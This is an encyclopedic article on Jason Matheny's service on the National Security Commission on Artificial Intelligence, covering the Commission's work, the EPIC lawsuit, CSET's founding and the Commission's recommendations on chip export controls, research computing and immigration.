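# Jason Matheny on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

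## What was the Commission, and what did Jason Matheny bring to it?

Jason Matheny is an American national security official and researcher who has led RAND, a large non-profit policy research organisation, since July 2022. From 2018 to 2021 he was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the President on what artificial intelligence meant for American security and defence. The Commission's advice covered computer chips, computing power and the supply of skilled people, among many other subjects.

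Before joining the Commission, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies. Soon after his appointment to the Commission, he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studied many of the same questions as the Commission. He then returned to government. U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) describes him as leading White House policy on technology and national security before he moved to RAND. Because he held these posts so close together, it is easy to credit the Commission's work to Matheny, or his work to the Commission, without much evidence, though the dates help distinguish them.

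### Mandate and membership

Congress created the Commission in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law on US defence policy. Section 1051 told the Commission to consider how the United States could advance AI and machine learning "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". A set of early briefing papers, NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), divides this mandate into ten subjects. They include American competitiveness in AI, ways to keep a technological advantage, foreign investment in the field, public and private spending on research, and incentives to recruit leading talent. The list also covers military risks, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation, as well as ethics and shared standards for data. The tenth subject is anything else the Commission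 thought relevant to the common defence. This wide mandate gave the commissioners a good deal of freedom to choose what to focus on.

President Donald Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018. It placed the Commission in the executive branch but let members of Congress appoint 12 of its 15 members. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the Commission but argued that the separation of powers ruled out this arrangement. He said his administration would treat the Commission as an independent entity outside the executive branch.

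Six committees filled the 12 congressional seats. On each committee, the chair appointed one commissioner and the senior member from the other party appointed one. Republicans held both chambers in 2018, so every chair was a Republican.

| Committee | Chair's choice | Senior Democrat's choice |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft |
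| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition official | Robert Work, former deputy secretary of defense |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy, Amazon Web Services | Mignon Clyburn, former member of the Federal Communications Commission |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University | Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition |
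| House Intelligence | Safra Catz, Oracle | Steve Chien, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny, formerly of IARPA | Chris Darby, In-Q-Tel |

The Defense Department chose William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. The Commerce Department chose Gilman Louie, the founding head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund. Schmidt became chair and Work vice chair.

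Large technology companies were heavily represented on the Commission. The trade publication Inside Defense noted that Oracle and Amazon, which both had executives on it, were fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud contract. Matheny, like Darby and Louie, belonged to a smaller group with a background in intelligence, and he was the only commissioner who had run a research agency inside the government's intelligence community. He had no company's product to defend, and he knew from experience what such agencies could buy and build.

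Senator Richard Burr, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, picked Matheny. Inside Defense reported the choice at the time, and NSCAI's list of members also names Burr as the nominator. The appointment became formal on 14 November 2018, when the Senate's presiding officer announced it on behalf of the majority leader and the chairman of the intelligence committee, identifying both only by office, according to the Congressional Record (2018). Burr may have chosen Matheny slightly earlier, since the deadline for appointments was 13 November. Neither Inside Defense nor the Commission gives Burr's reasons.

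### From the first meeting to the final report

The Commission had a small budget and started late. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), a defence trade press article, put the budget at $10 million and said the full membership was announced on 18 January 2019. The act had called for a first report within 180 days, by early February, but the commissioners did not meet until 11 March 2019, in Arlington, Virginia.

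The commissioners agreed to meet as a full group every other month and to split into four working groups, which each took one subject and met monthly. A staff of about 20 prepared the meetings. In a draft of the update that went to Congress that July, NSCAI (2019) counted more than 100 briefings since March, some classified, on AI in government, academia and business.

The July update described how the Commission would operate and made no policy recommendations. Work defended this in C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019), saying that the technology was moving so fast that the commissioners might have had to change any early advice. The early briefing papers had scheduled the final report for October 2020, just before a presidential election. By August 2019 the Commission was planning it for 2021, when the winner would be in office.

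The Commission issued an interim report in November 2019. Edwards (2019), in *AI National Security Commission Issues Interim Report to Congress*, described it as a first evaluation of AI and national security with some initial steps for the government. The report also introduced the term "lines of effort", which the Commission used from then on for the main areas of its recommendations.

After that the Commission stopped holding its advice back. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), issued in March, came under six headings:

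- more money for AI research and development
- faster use of AI in the Defense Department
- a stronger AI workforce
- American leadership in AI hardware and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks
- cooperation with allies
- ethical and responsible AI

An appendix supplied draft legislation so that a congressional office could copy it directly into a bill. The commissioners voted on a second set of recommendations in a live-streamed meeting in July 2020. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) explains that this was their first public meeting, and that a federal court had just ordered the Commission to open its meetings to the public. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* followed in October.

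On 1 March 2021 the Commission approved its final report and sent it to the White House and Congress. *National Security Commission on AI approves final report* (Doubleday, 2021) summed up the report's subject as technology competition with China over the coming decade. NSCAI's *Final Report* has 16 chapters of recommendations and a companion set of "Blueprints for Action", which set out what departments and agencies should do and include draft laws and executive orders. By the time the report was approved, Congress had written some of the Commission's earlier recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The Commission spent its last months pressing for the rest, and dissolved in October 2021.

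According to the preface to the final report, the Commission planned from the spring of 2019 to give continuous advice. Work's remarks that August suggest a more cautious start. The preface also records that the commissioners reached consensus on the report, and Broadband Breakfast reported that their July 2020 vote on the second set of recommendations was unanimous. Consensus made the advice easier for both parties to accept, but it makes any one member's contribution hard to identify. Matheny is listed in the same way as the other 14 commissioners on both the 2020 recommendations and the final report.

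### Extinction risk, forecasting and IARPA

Burr's nominee had an unusual background for a defence panel. According to a biography that the Commission's staff compiled in December 2018, Matheny worked on existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute before joining IARPA. He also helped found New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on growing meat from cells.

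Matheny stated the first interest most clearly in "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", a paper he published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007. He argued from expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. An event that wipes out humanity may be very unlikely in any given century, but it would also prevent every life that might have followed, and that number could be enormous. Even if an expensive precaution reduces the probability only slightly, it can therefore cost little for each life it saves. Matheny worked through the example of defending the Earth against large asteroids. The result depends heavily on how much weight future people get. If their lives are discounted steeply, as economists often discount future money, most of the benefit disappears.

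The paper is only indirectly relevant to the Commission. Someone who reasons this way will tend to take rare, very large harms from new technology seriously, and several items in the Commission's mandate, above all the one on escalation, gave commissioners an opportunity to consider such harms. Whether Matheny did so has to be judged from his conduct as a commissioner, since the paper dates from 2007.

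Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 as a programme manager, the official who designs a research programme, picks the teams and judges their results. One of his programmes, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), paid rival research teams to collect probability forecasts from thousands of volunteers on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a given leader would leave office by a given date. The teams also had to find the most accurate ways of combining those forecasts. Matheny drew a lesson from ACE that was awkward for an intelligence agency. He told the magazine *Washingtonian* in 2015 that people with the traditional markers of expertise are typically not the most accurate forecasters. Another of his programmes, Open Source Indicators, looked for early signs of events such as unrest and disease outbreaks in publicly available data.

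He rose through the agency's management and directed it from 2015 to 2018. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to the final report, adds that he was also an Assistant Director of National Intelligence, a senior post in the office that oversees all the US intelligence agencies.

While at IARPA, Matheny co-chaired the government task force on AI that wrote the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, a side task that was closer to the Commission's work than any of his other jobs. The plan, which the White House released in October 2016, set priorities for federal spending on AI research. Its seven strategies included long-term investment in research, the safety and security of AI systems, shared public datasets and testing environments, and a better understanding of the workforce that the field would need. Some of these are close to what the Commission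 recommended four and five years later, but they were also common themes in AI policy by then, and many people contributed to the plan. There is at least one direct link, since the Commission included the plan's new edition when it listed the main government efforts on AI for Congress in July 2019.

### The founding of CSET

On 28 February 2019, less than two weeks before the Commission first met, Georgetown University announced CSET, a centre in its Walsh School of Foreign Service with Matheny as founding director. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised nonpartisan analysis of the security implications of AI and other new technologies for policymakers and scholars. Matheny argued that demand for such analysis far exceeded supply. The Washington Post's *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) quoted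 him as saying that technologists often overlook the details of policy and policymakers the details of technology. Georgetown's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* again presented the centre as a bridge between the two groups.

The money came from a single source, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It recommended $55 million over five years to launch the centre, more than five times the budget first reported for the Commission. The funder dates the award to January 2019 and lists it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so it evidently saw the centre as part of its work on the dangers of the technology, whereas Georgetown, in its announcement, spoke more broadly of national security. Open Philanthropy later enlarged the grant, and CSET put the new total at more than $100 million.

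The Senate announced Matheny's appointment to the Commission three and a half months before Georgetown announced CSET. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019), the funder's announcement, was published on the same day as the university's; Luke Muehlhauser had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. The Commission's staff biography of 17 December 2018 describes Matheny as the former director of IARPA and does not mention Georgetown. The dates indicate that Congress picked a former intelligence official who later became the head of a think tank, though the final report lists him under "Georgetown University", which could suggest that he already held that position. Planning for CSET had probably begun by November 2018, since few funders settle a grant of this size within weeks, and Burr's office may or may not have known about it.

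CSET had published nothing when Matheny was appointed, so its publications cannot have been a reason for choosing him. The appointment could still have influenced CSET's work, because from the Commission's first meeting onward he was both a commissioner and the head of a well-funded research centre on the same subjects.

### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, usually by comparing causes on evidence and expected value. Many of its members prioritize preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. The reasoning in Matheny's 2007 paper is very close to theirs.

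Matheny's documented ties to effective altruism are a public talk, a former employer and a funder. In June 2017, while he was running IARPA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, posted his talk "Effective altruism in government". The Future of Humanity Institute, where he had worked, produced much of the research on extinction risk that the movement drew on. Open Philanthropy, which paid for CSET, has been the largest funder of causes that effective altruists favour. CSET later drew criticism in the press over its links to the movement.

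Matheny was associated with effective altruism and spoke about it openly while in public office. The association is weak evidence about what he did with his seat, and the Republican senator who appointed him had no documented link to the movement. The Commission's biographies of Matheny don't mention effective altruism. The December 2018 biography describes the research on existential risks, but the one in the final report keeps only the name of Oxford University from that description.

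## What did Matheny do as a commissioner?

Matheny chaired the Commission's working group on international cooperation and competitiveness. He also supported a special project on the responsible use of AI, and in 2020 he explained the Commission's advice on allies and export controls in interviews. The evidence for 2019 comes mainly from internal records that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group for privacy and open government, obtained by suing the Commission. The records show in detail who met, when, and which outsiders gave briefings, but the Commission blacked out most of what Matheny's group concluded.

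### The working groups

Matheny's working group is number 5 in the early records and number 4 in the later ones because the number of groups fell from five to four. Yll Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, listed all five on 24 April 2019 in *Status Update* (Bajraktari, 2019). Mignon Clyburn's group on public-private partnerships met once in Silicon Valley and then disbanded, and the staff continued its work as a special project.

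| Working group | Chair | Other commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Andrew Moore | Eric Schmidt, Eric Horvitz |
| National security applications of AI | Safra Catz | Ken Ford, Katharina McFarland, Andy Jassy, Steve Chien |
| Workforce | José-Marie Griffiths | Robert Work, William Mark, Mignon Clyburn |
| International cooperation and competitiveness | Jason Matheny | Chris Darby, Gilman Louie |

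The status emails list the group's members without naming a chair, but the agendas for its May and June 2019 meetings (NSCAI, 2020) both list Matheny as "WG Chair". A summary of the May meeting, released separately (NSCAI, 2020), also identifies him as chair. Chairs had some control over what their groups heard. For example, the workforce group's staff needed Griffiths's approval for every expert they invited to its first meeting. If the same rule applied in Matheny's group, he could decide who briefed it.

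His two colleagues were Louie, who had founded In-Q-Tel, and Darby, who now ran it. The group was made up of the three commissioners with intelligence backgrounds, while the research group's members all came from Google or Microsoft.

The group's objective was to find non-military steps that would keep the United States from losing its advantage in AI to adversaries, and to look for cooperation that the United States could lead. The summary of the May meeting divides this into five subjects:

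- how far to compete with adversaries and how far to remain entangled with them
- engagement with allies and partners
- norms, benchmarks and standards for AI
- immigration and talent policy
- the effects of regulation, and technology transfer, meaning the movement of know-how and equipment to other countries

Matheny thus began with formal responsibility for skilled immigration and technology export controls, two subjects that became prominent in the Commission's advice. He soon shared responsibility for immigration with the workforce group. The agenda for that group's meeting on 9 September, which NSCAI (2020) released, includes a decision on when to move staff to immigration and education. NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019), a set of summaries from several groups, records that Griffiths and her colleagues chose to begin the move.

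### China in May, allies in June

Matheny's group first met on 7 May 2019 at the Pentagon, for a full day on China. Three of the four main sessions were classified. The agenda began with a talk on China's foreign policy aims by an official from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Briefers from the intelligence agencies, the FBI and a Pentagon office for economic analysis then covered how China was using AI to pursue those aims. At the lunch session, the analyst Greg Allen spoke about how China was creating the conditions for AI dominance at home. The last session covered what the US government had to change to stay competitive.

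Two outside experts helped lead the discussion: Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The commissioners' reading included Scharre's essay on the dangers of an AI arms race. The essay would have suited Matheny's long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, but Scharre's role in the meeting is enough to explain the choice.

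The group's meeting on 20 June focused on allies. The agenda began with a State Department adviser speaking about the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and the G20. It then gave diplomats from Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union about an hour each, and listed a session on India that was still to be confirmed. The commissioners wanted to learn how these governments saw AI and national security, and how alliances could help the United States compete with Russia and China.

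Bajraktari wrote on 1 July that this meeting had produced some initial ideas for the Commission's special project on data. The commissioners received the project's draft framework later that month. It assigned Matheny's group the question of how allies could share data to keep an advantage over adversaries.

In the agendas, the staff identified Matheny as a former IARPA director in May and, in June, as a member of Georgetown University, where he had been running CSET since the winter. In an email of 1 July, Bajraktari announced that a new staff member had joined from Georgetown to support the group Matheny chaired, and listed CSET among many organisations that the staff had recently consulted. This is an early case of someone moving from Matheny's university to his group, but the hire may have had nothing to do with CSET. Georgetown is a large university with several security programmes,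 and the Commission removed the new staff member's name before releasing the email.

Over the summer the staff of each working group wrote a memo on what the group had learned. The commissioners were to discuss the memos in September, and the staff would then use them in the interim report. Schmidt also asked for a shared list of what the commissioners believed to be true about AI and security. The staff drafted it and asked for comments, and Jassy sent several. Because the staff drafted text that could go out under all 15 commissioners' names, it is hard to tell whether a given idea came from a commissioner or from the staff.

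According to Bajraktari's schedule, Matheny's group was to meet again on 16 September, and to meet with the special project on public-private partnerships the next day. The Commission blacked out the topics of both meetings.

After the interim report of November 2019, the Commission divided its work by lines of effort instead of working groups. CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019) lists five of them, including research investment, talent and the protection of American technical advantages. Matheny became responsible for cooperation with allies. On the Commission's podcast, *National Security Commission on AI*, Darby later spoke about protecting technical advantages and about hardware, and Louie spoke about international standards bodies. The three men seem to have divided their old working group's subjects among themselves, with Darby taking hardware, though Matheny continued to speak about export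 controls.

### The project on responsible use

The special projects covered partnerships with companies, data, and the ethics of using AI in national security, all subjects that concerned every working group. On 28 May 2019 Bajraktari invited the commissioners to contribute to any of them. By 17 June, according to an email in the same file as NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020), Griffiths and Matheny were supporting the project on responsible use. Participation seems to have been voluntary, so Matheny's choice is a small sign of personal interest. The project was also the part of his Commission work closest to his earlier research on catastrophic risks.

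By then the staff had consulted the Defense Innovation Board (a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon), the OECD and RAND about principles and codes of conduct for AI. They had asked psychologists and think tanks about bias in AI systems, and Pentagon officials about how the department reviews autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They had also looked at ethical problems from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Two AI ethicists, one from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and one from Carnegie Mellon University, agreed to advise the project.

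Progress was slow. The staff first hoped to hold a briefing in July, then planned a meeting for September, and then settled on 10 October, less than four weeks before the interim report went to Congress. No finished product appears in the status emails, which run from April to September and so end before that meeting. Ethical and responsible AI became one of the six headings of the Commission's March 2020 recommendations, and the project probably contributed to it. In December 2020, however, it was Horvitz who presented the Commission's work on the subject on its podcast.

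EPIC credited the commissioners with recommending mandatory risk assessments for government AI systems, an independent auditor, and a task force to propose legal restrictions in their final report. But EPIC had asked for binding limits on the use of AI, and it objected that the commissioners proposed none and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. Matheny joined the consensus behind the report, so he accepted this position at least as part of a package, though he may have wanted something stricter or looser.

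### Interviews in 2020

From March 2020, the Commission published its advice every quarter. It said this was partly because that year's timetable for the budget and the defence bill gave it a chance to be useful before its final report was ready. Commissioners then explained the recommendations in public. Matheny spoke at least three times that year to *Eye on A.I.*, a podcast by longtime New York Times journalist Craig S. Smith.

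In the first interview, on 27 May, Matheny discussed what Eye on A.I. (2020) called "his line of effort", cooperation with key allies and partners. He presented three proposals:

- The government should appoint a senior official as its national security point of contact for AI.
- It should convene a working group with several allies on collaboration and interoperability, which is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to operate together.
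- It should hold AI war games, exercises in which officials act out a conflict to test their plans.

The first two would make it easier for foreign governments to coordinate with Washington on AI. Matheny's group had heard in June 2019 that Japan, Britain and Australia each had its own AI strategy, and a foreign official who wanted to coordinate with Washington could have faced a dozen agencies with AI programmes. War games can teach players how AI might help a commander and how it might speed up a crisis beyond anyone's control.

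On 19 August Matheny returned to talk about export controls. Eye on A.I. summarised the episode as covering the Commission's recommendations on sensitive technology and "the difficult problem of protecting digital assets like algorithms and data". Algorithms are harder to control than machines that pass through customs, because people can email them abroad and researchers openly publish many of the most important ones. CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020), a short notice of the same episode, also listed AI safety as a topic.

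In the third interview, released on 28 October 2020, Matheny told Eye on A.I. about coordinating AI development with NATO and making India the focus of American AI strategy in the Indo-Pacific, as a counterweight to China. In remarks that appear in CSET's *NATO Targets AI Interoperability*, he said NATO was not far behind the US military in adopting AI, "but we want it to be further ahead". India, which had been the only tentative entry on his group's agenda in June 2019, was now central to the advice he was presenting.

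The interviews are good evidence of the subjects on which Matheny represented the Commission, but weaker evidence of what he contributed, because he was explaining recommendations that all 15 members had adopted. His two roles also overlapped. CSET, the centre he directed, helped publicise the Commission's advice by posting an article based on the May interview on its website.

### EPIC v. AI Commission

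EPIC first asked for access in February 2019, before the commissioners had met, in a request to the Defense Department. It sent another request to the Commission on 11 September, and on 27 September it sued the Department, the Commission and Schmidt. In its complaint, EPIC (2019) accused the Commission of violating two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available.

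EPIC's broader criticism was that a body with influence over national policy had made its decisions "largely in secret" for a year. The Commission held dozens of plenary and working group meetings in that time, including five of the full membership between March 2019 and January 2020, and admitted the public to none of them. EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020) includes press releases that the Commission issued after the plenaries of March, May and July 2019, so the public could know that those meetings had taken place, but had no chance to listen or object. Some closed meetings were easier to justify than others. Classified briefings took up much of the day that Matheny's group spent on China, while the agenda for its June meeting with allied diplomats marks no session as classified, though diplomats may speak more freely in private.

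Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington denied EPIC's request for a preliminary injunction in October 2019. The government then asked him to dismiss the FOIA claims. On 3 December he refused, ruling that the Commission was an agency subject to FOIA. The ruling was hard to reconcile with Trump's promise to treat the Commission as outside the executive branch. The Commission began handing over records in late January 2020.

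After the ruling that the Commission was subject to FOIA, the government argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. McFadden rejected the argument on 1 June 2020, calling the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting". FOIA required the Commission to produce existing records on request, while FACA required it to document its activities as it went along. He ordered the Commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

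The order came too late to open the working group meetings of 2019. It opened the plenaries from July 2020, but the commissioners voted unanimously that month and reached consensus on the final report, so neither decision does much to distinguish Matheny from his colleagues.

The Commission also withheld much of what EPIC had requested. NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), the list in which it justified each redaction to the court, relies mostly on two FOIA exemptions. One protects personal privacy, and the Commission used it to remove staff names. The other protects internal deliberation, on the ground that disclosure would "chill open and frank discussions" among officials and could confuse the public. The Commission used this second exemption to withhold all eight pages of minutes from the first plenary and an April 2019 draft agenda for Matheny's group.

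The only fully legible decision in the summary of the group's first meeting is to keep holding full-day meetings. Other groups' conclusions are more legible. The research group agreed in June 2019 that the American lead in AI research was at risk sooner than people appreciated. The workforce group agreed in September that the government was unlikely to attract AI talent through pay and would have to rely on scholarships and the appeal of public service.

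According to the index, some of the withheld passages about the 20 June meeting with allies concern ideas that were never completed for a full Commission report. Those passages could show what Matheny's group favoured before the staff and the other commissioners revised its work. His correspondence might too, but the batches of commissioners' emails that EPIC lists among the later releases come from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore.

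## How much did Matheny and CSET shape the recommendations on chips, computing power and talent?

The advice on chipmaking equipment in the Commission's final report is close to what CSET recommended at about the same time, and the Commission cited CSET for part of it. The two bodies made similar arguments about talent, but several of the Commission's specific proposals have other documented sources. CSET had published little on computing power that the Commission could have used.

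### Chipmaking equipment

An advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 production steps in several countries. In the CSET policy brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) looked for the inputs that China could get only from the United States and its allies, and called them chokepoints. Lithography machines are the clearest case. Only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, all made by the Dutch company ASML, can mass-produce chips at the 5-nanometre "node" or below. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. The older argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, made by ASML and the Japanese company Nikon, can produce 28-nanometre chips, and the best of them can go below 16 nanometres. A country without these machines can't make advanced chips in volume, even if it has plenty of money, engineers and chip designs.

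In NSCAI's *Technology Protection Blueprint for Action* (2021), the part of the final report on export controls and research security, the commissioners expected controls on AI algorithms to fail because algorithms are so widely available. They also thought that sweeping controls on ordinary chips could do American industry more harm than good. They preferred to restrict a few machines, and recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt presumptive denial for exports of EUV and ArF immersion equipment to China, including parts such as EUV light sources and mirrors. A shortage of parts would also make it harder for Chinese factories to repair the machines they already had. This went further than existing policy, which restricted only EUV machines, according to van Gerven in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*.

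The Commission's goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making chips. By Khan's count, China's best factories were already three generations behind the state of the art. But the leading factories were in Taiwan and South Korea, and Intel, the main American manufacturer, was falling behind, so the United States' own lead over China was smaller. To rebuild production at home, the Commission proposed a refundable tax credit worth 40 percent of a company's investment in chip factories.

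| Subject | NSCAI, March 2021 | Khan, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Presumptive denial for EUV and ArF immersion | Presumptive denial for EUV and ArF immersion |
| Other equipment | Review existing controls, then consider more | Presumptive denial for advanced equipment generally |
| Materials and software | No new controls | Controls on key materials and factory software, with chip design software as a fallback |
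| Finished chips | Sellers of high-end AI chips certify that buyers will not use them for human rights abuses, and report sales to China | Allow most civilian sales, but restrict uses such as surveillance, military AI and nuclear weapons design |
| Help for industry | 40 percent tax credit, research funding | Research partnerships, financial incentives for new factories |
| Goal | A lead of two generations | Continued Chinese dependence on imported advanced chips |

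The shared reasoning about allies is stronger evidence of CSET's influence than the shared list of equipment, which proves little because anyone who studied the industry would have noticed EUV machines. Khan argued that public research money could compensate companies for lost sales and persuade allied governments to join the controls. The Commission made nearly the same argument in a note, saying that new American factories would give toolmakers new customers, which mattered most for allied governments reluctant to hurt their own companies.

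The tax credit came from Congress, where a 2020 bill, the *CHIPS for America Act*, already contained one. The version that became law two years later set the credit at 25 percent, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024).

Khan's brief appeared about two months before the final report, too late to have started the Commission on this course. NSCAI's October 2020 recommendations already had a section of nearly 50 pages on protecting American technology advantages, and its *Draft Final Report* (2021), from the same month as Khan's brief, had chapters on microelectronics and technology protection. Earlier CSET papers are more likely to have influenced the Commission. Khan wrote one in December 2019 on keeping the American and allied advantage in AI chips. Two months later Carrick Flynn, also at CSET, argued that controls on general-purpose AI software were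 unlikely to work and that controls on chipmaking equipment were more promising, a view the Commission later took. By November 2019, however, the Commission had already made the protection of technical advantages a line of effort, so these papers could have shaped the details of its advice but probably not the choice of subject. Matheny could also have carried ideas between the two bodies, in either direction, before either of them published anything.

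Four of the 51 notes to the technology protection blueprint cite CSET, six times in all. Two of them cite Khan. One supports a technical statement about what each type of lithography machine can produce, and the other supports the idea of working with Japan and Britain to control atomic layer etching tools as well. On presumptive denial itself, the Commission cited a Reuters report that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch in 2019 to block an EUV sale to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. So the government was already pursuing part of this policy when the Commission had barely begun its work and before CSET had published its chip papers.

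### Costs and Chinese self-sufficiency

Export controls cost exporters money, and by the Commission's figures China bought 29 percent of the world's imported chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018. In *Technology Protection*, the related chapter of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners acknowledged that too much protection could stifle innovation and too little would give competitors access to sensitive technology. They proposed to limit the damage by restricting only the machines that matter most, acting with allies so that no foreign rival could take the sales, and paying for new factories at home.

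This plan protected American companies better than allied ones. ASML and Nikon make the lithography machines, while the large American toolmakers mostly sell other equipment, so Dutch and Japanese companies would have borne most of the initial cost. Sales to new American factories could make up for some of it, but only if Congress funded the factories soon enough and they bought enough machines.

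Another objection is that controls encourage China to build its own tools. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that the existing controls were pushing China to develop equipment and buy from third countries, which would ultimately hurt American technology leadership. The usual reply is that China decided to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets China published in September 2015, including domestic production of immersion lithography machines before 2025.

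The reply is correct about China's intentions, but spending is a better measure of effort. Khan found that China had given only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies to equipment and materials, compared with 65 percent to chip factories. The government evidently saw little urgency in replacing foreign tools while Chinese chipmakers could still buy them, and controls made it urgent. The Commission had already accepted part of this argument. Its draft executive order said such policies were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks", and told officials to estimate how long a competitor would need to develop a substitute.

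The delay in China's access to EUV machines has lasted so far. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* credits American and allied controls with keeping the machines out of China and limiting Huawei's output of AI chips to a fraction of what the American-led industry makes. The Commission's advice on older machines has had less effect. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes continued sales to China of "vast quantities" of other capable equipment, including lithography machines from ASML.

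### Computing power and research budgets

University researchers have far less computing power than researchers in industry. According to a Stanford report quoted by the Atlantic Council, academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. The Commission wanted the government to close some of this gap with a National AI Research Resource. In the defence act for fiscal year 2021, Congress had already created a task force to plan one, so the Commission used its final report to push for the completion of work already under way.

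The Commission also wanted much more public money for research. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Blueprint for Action* (2021) asked Congress to keep doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research, which had been about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives the annual amounts, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The commissioners worried that companies were drawing professors and graduate students away from universities. They also proposed a National Technology Foundation, with a budget that would grow to $20 billion a year, to turn scientific results into working technology.

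These proposals show little sign of CSET's influence. Its main studies of computing power as a constraint on AI research came out in 2022 and 2023, after the Commission had dissolved. The second, a survey of AI researchers, gave some reason to doubt the case for the Research Resource, since most respondents did not see computing power as their main constraint. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, by contrast, was campaigning for a national research cloud while the Commission was at work.

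Matheny was not in the research working group either. Of its three members, Moore worked at Google, Horvitz worked at Microsoft, and Schmidt had been Google's chief executive. Both companies sell cloud computing, as does Amazon, whose cloud business Jassy ran. All three companies stood to gain if the government bought computing time for universities. The commissioners may still have sincerely believed in the proposal, and universities would have gained more from it than the companies.

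Congress has followed this advice only in part. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years (Stanford HAI, *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource*, 2023), and the Resource started in 2024 as a partnership between government and companies. The yearly doubling of research budgets never happened, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still calling for $32 billion a year. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt set up to continue the Commission's work, argued again that year for public research money and warned that China was subsidising computing power and supplying companies with data (SCSP, 2024).

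### Talent

In the Commission's boldest immigration proposal, NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021) called for green cards, which grant permanent residence, for everyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), not only in AI, at an accredited American university. Graduates would need a job offer in a STEM field and would have to pass a security check, but would not count towards the annual limits. CSET's *AI Commission*, an article from March 2021, reports an estimate of about 10,000 such green cards a year. The Commission also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year, and to create visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technologies.

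Some members of Congress wanted instead to bar Chinese citizens from studying these subjects in the United States, for fear that they would take technology home. The commissioners replied that immigration limits were too broad and would push American companies to do research abroad, where theft might be easier. Keeping Chinese researchers in the United States also deprived China of their skills.

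CSET's researchers used many of the same arguments, and Matheny had a direct part in starting their work. In the Brookings interview *Vying for Talent* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot recalled that Matheny had recruited him to the team and the grant proposal that led to CSET, where he began to study AI talent. CSET surveyed people with AI doctorates, and a third of those who had left the United States pointed to immigration constraints, according to a later summary (CSET, 2025). In its chapter on technology protection, the Commission cited a paper by Zwetsloot for the finding that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States. Johns Hopkins University published that paper, so a count of citations to CSET publications would miss it.

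Yet none of the 34 notes to the talent blueprint cites CSET, and several identify other sources:

- For the proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 doctoral fellowships, the Commission cited a 2019 report by the Council on Foreign Relations.
- In support of the visa for emerging technologies, it quoted an article in *Wired* by Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist.
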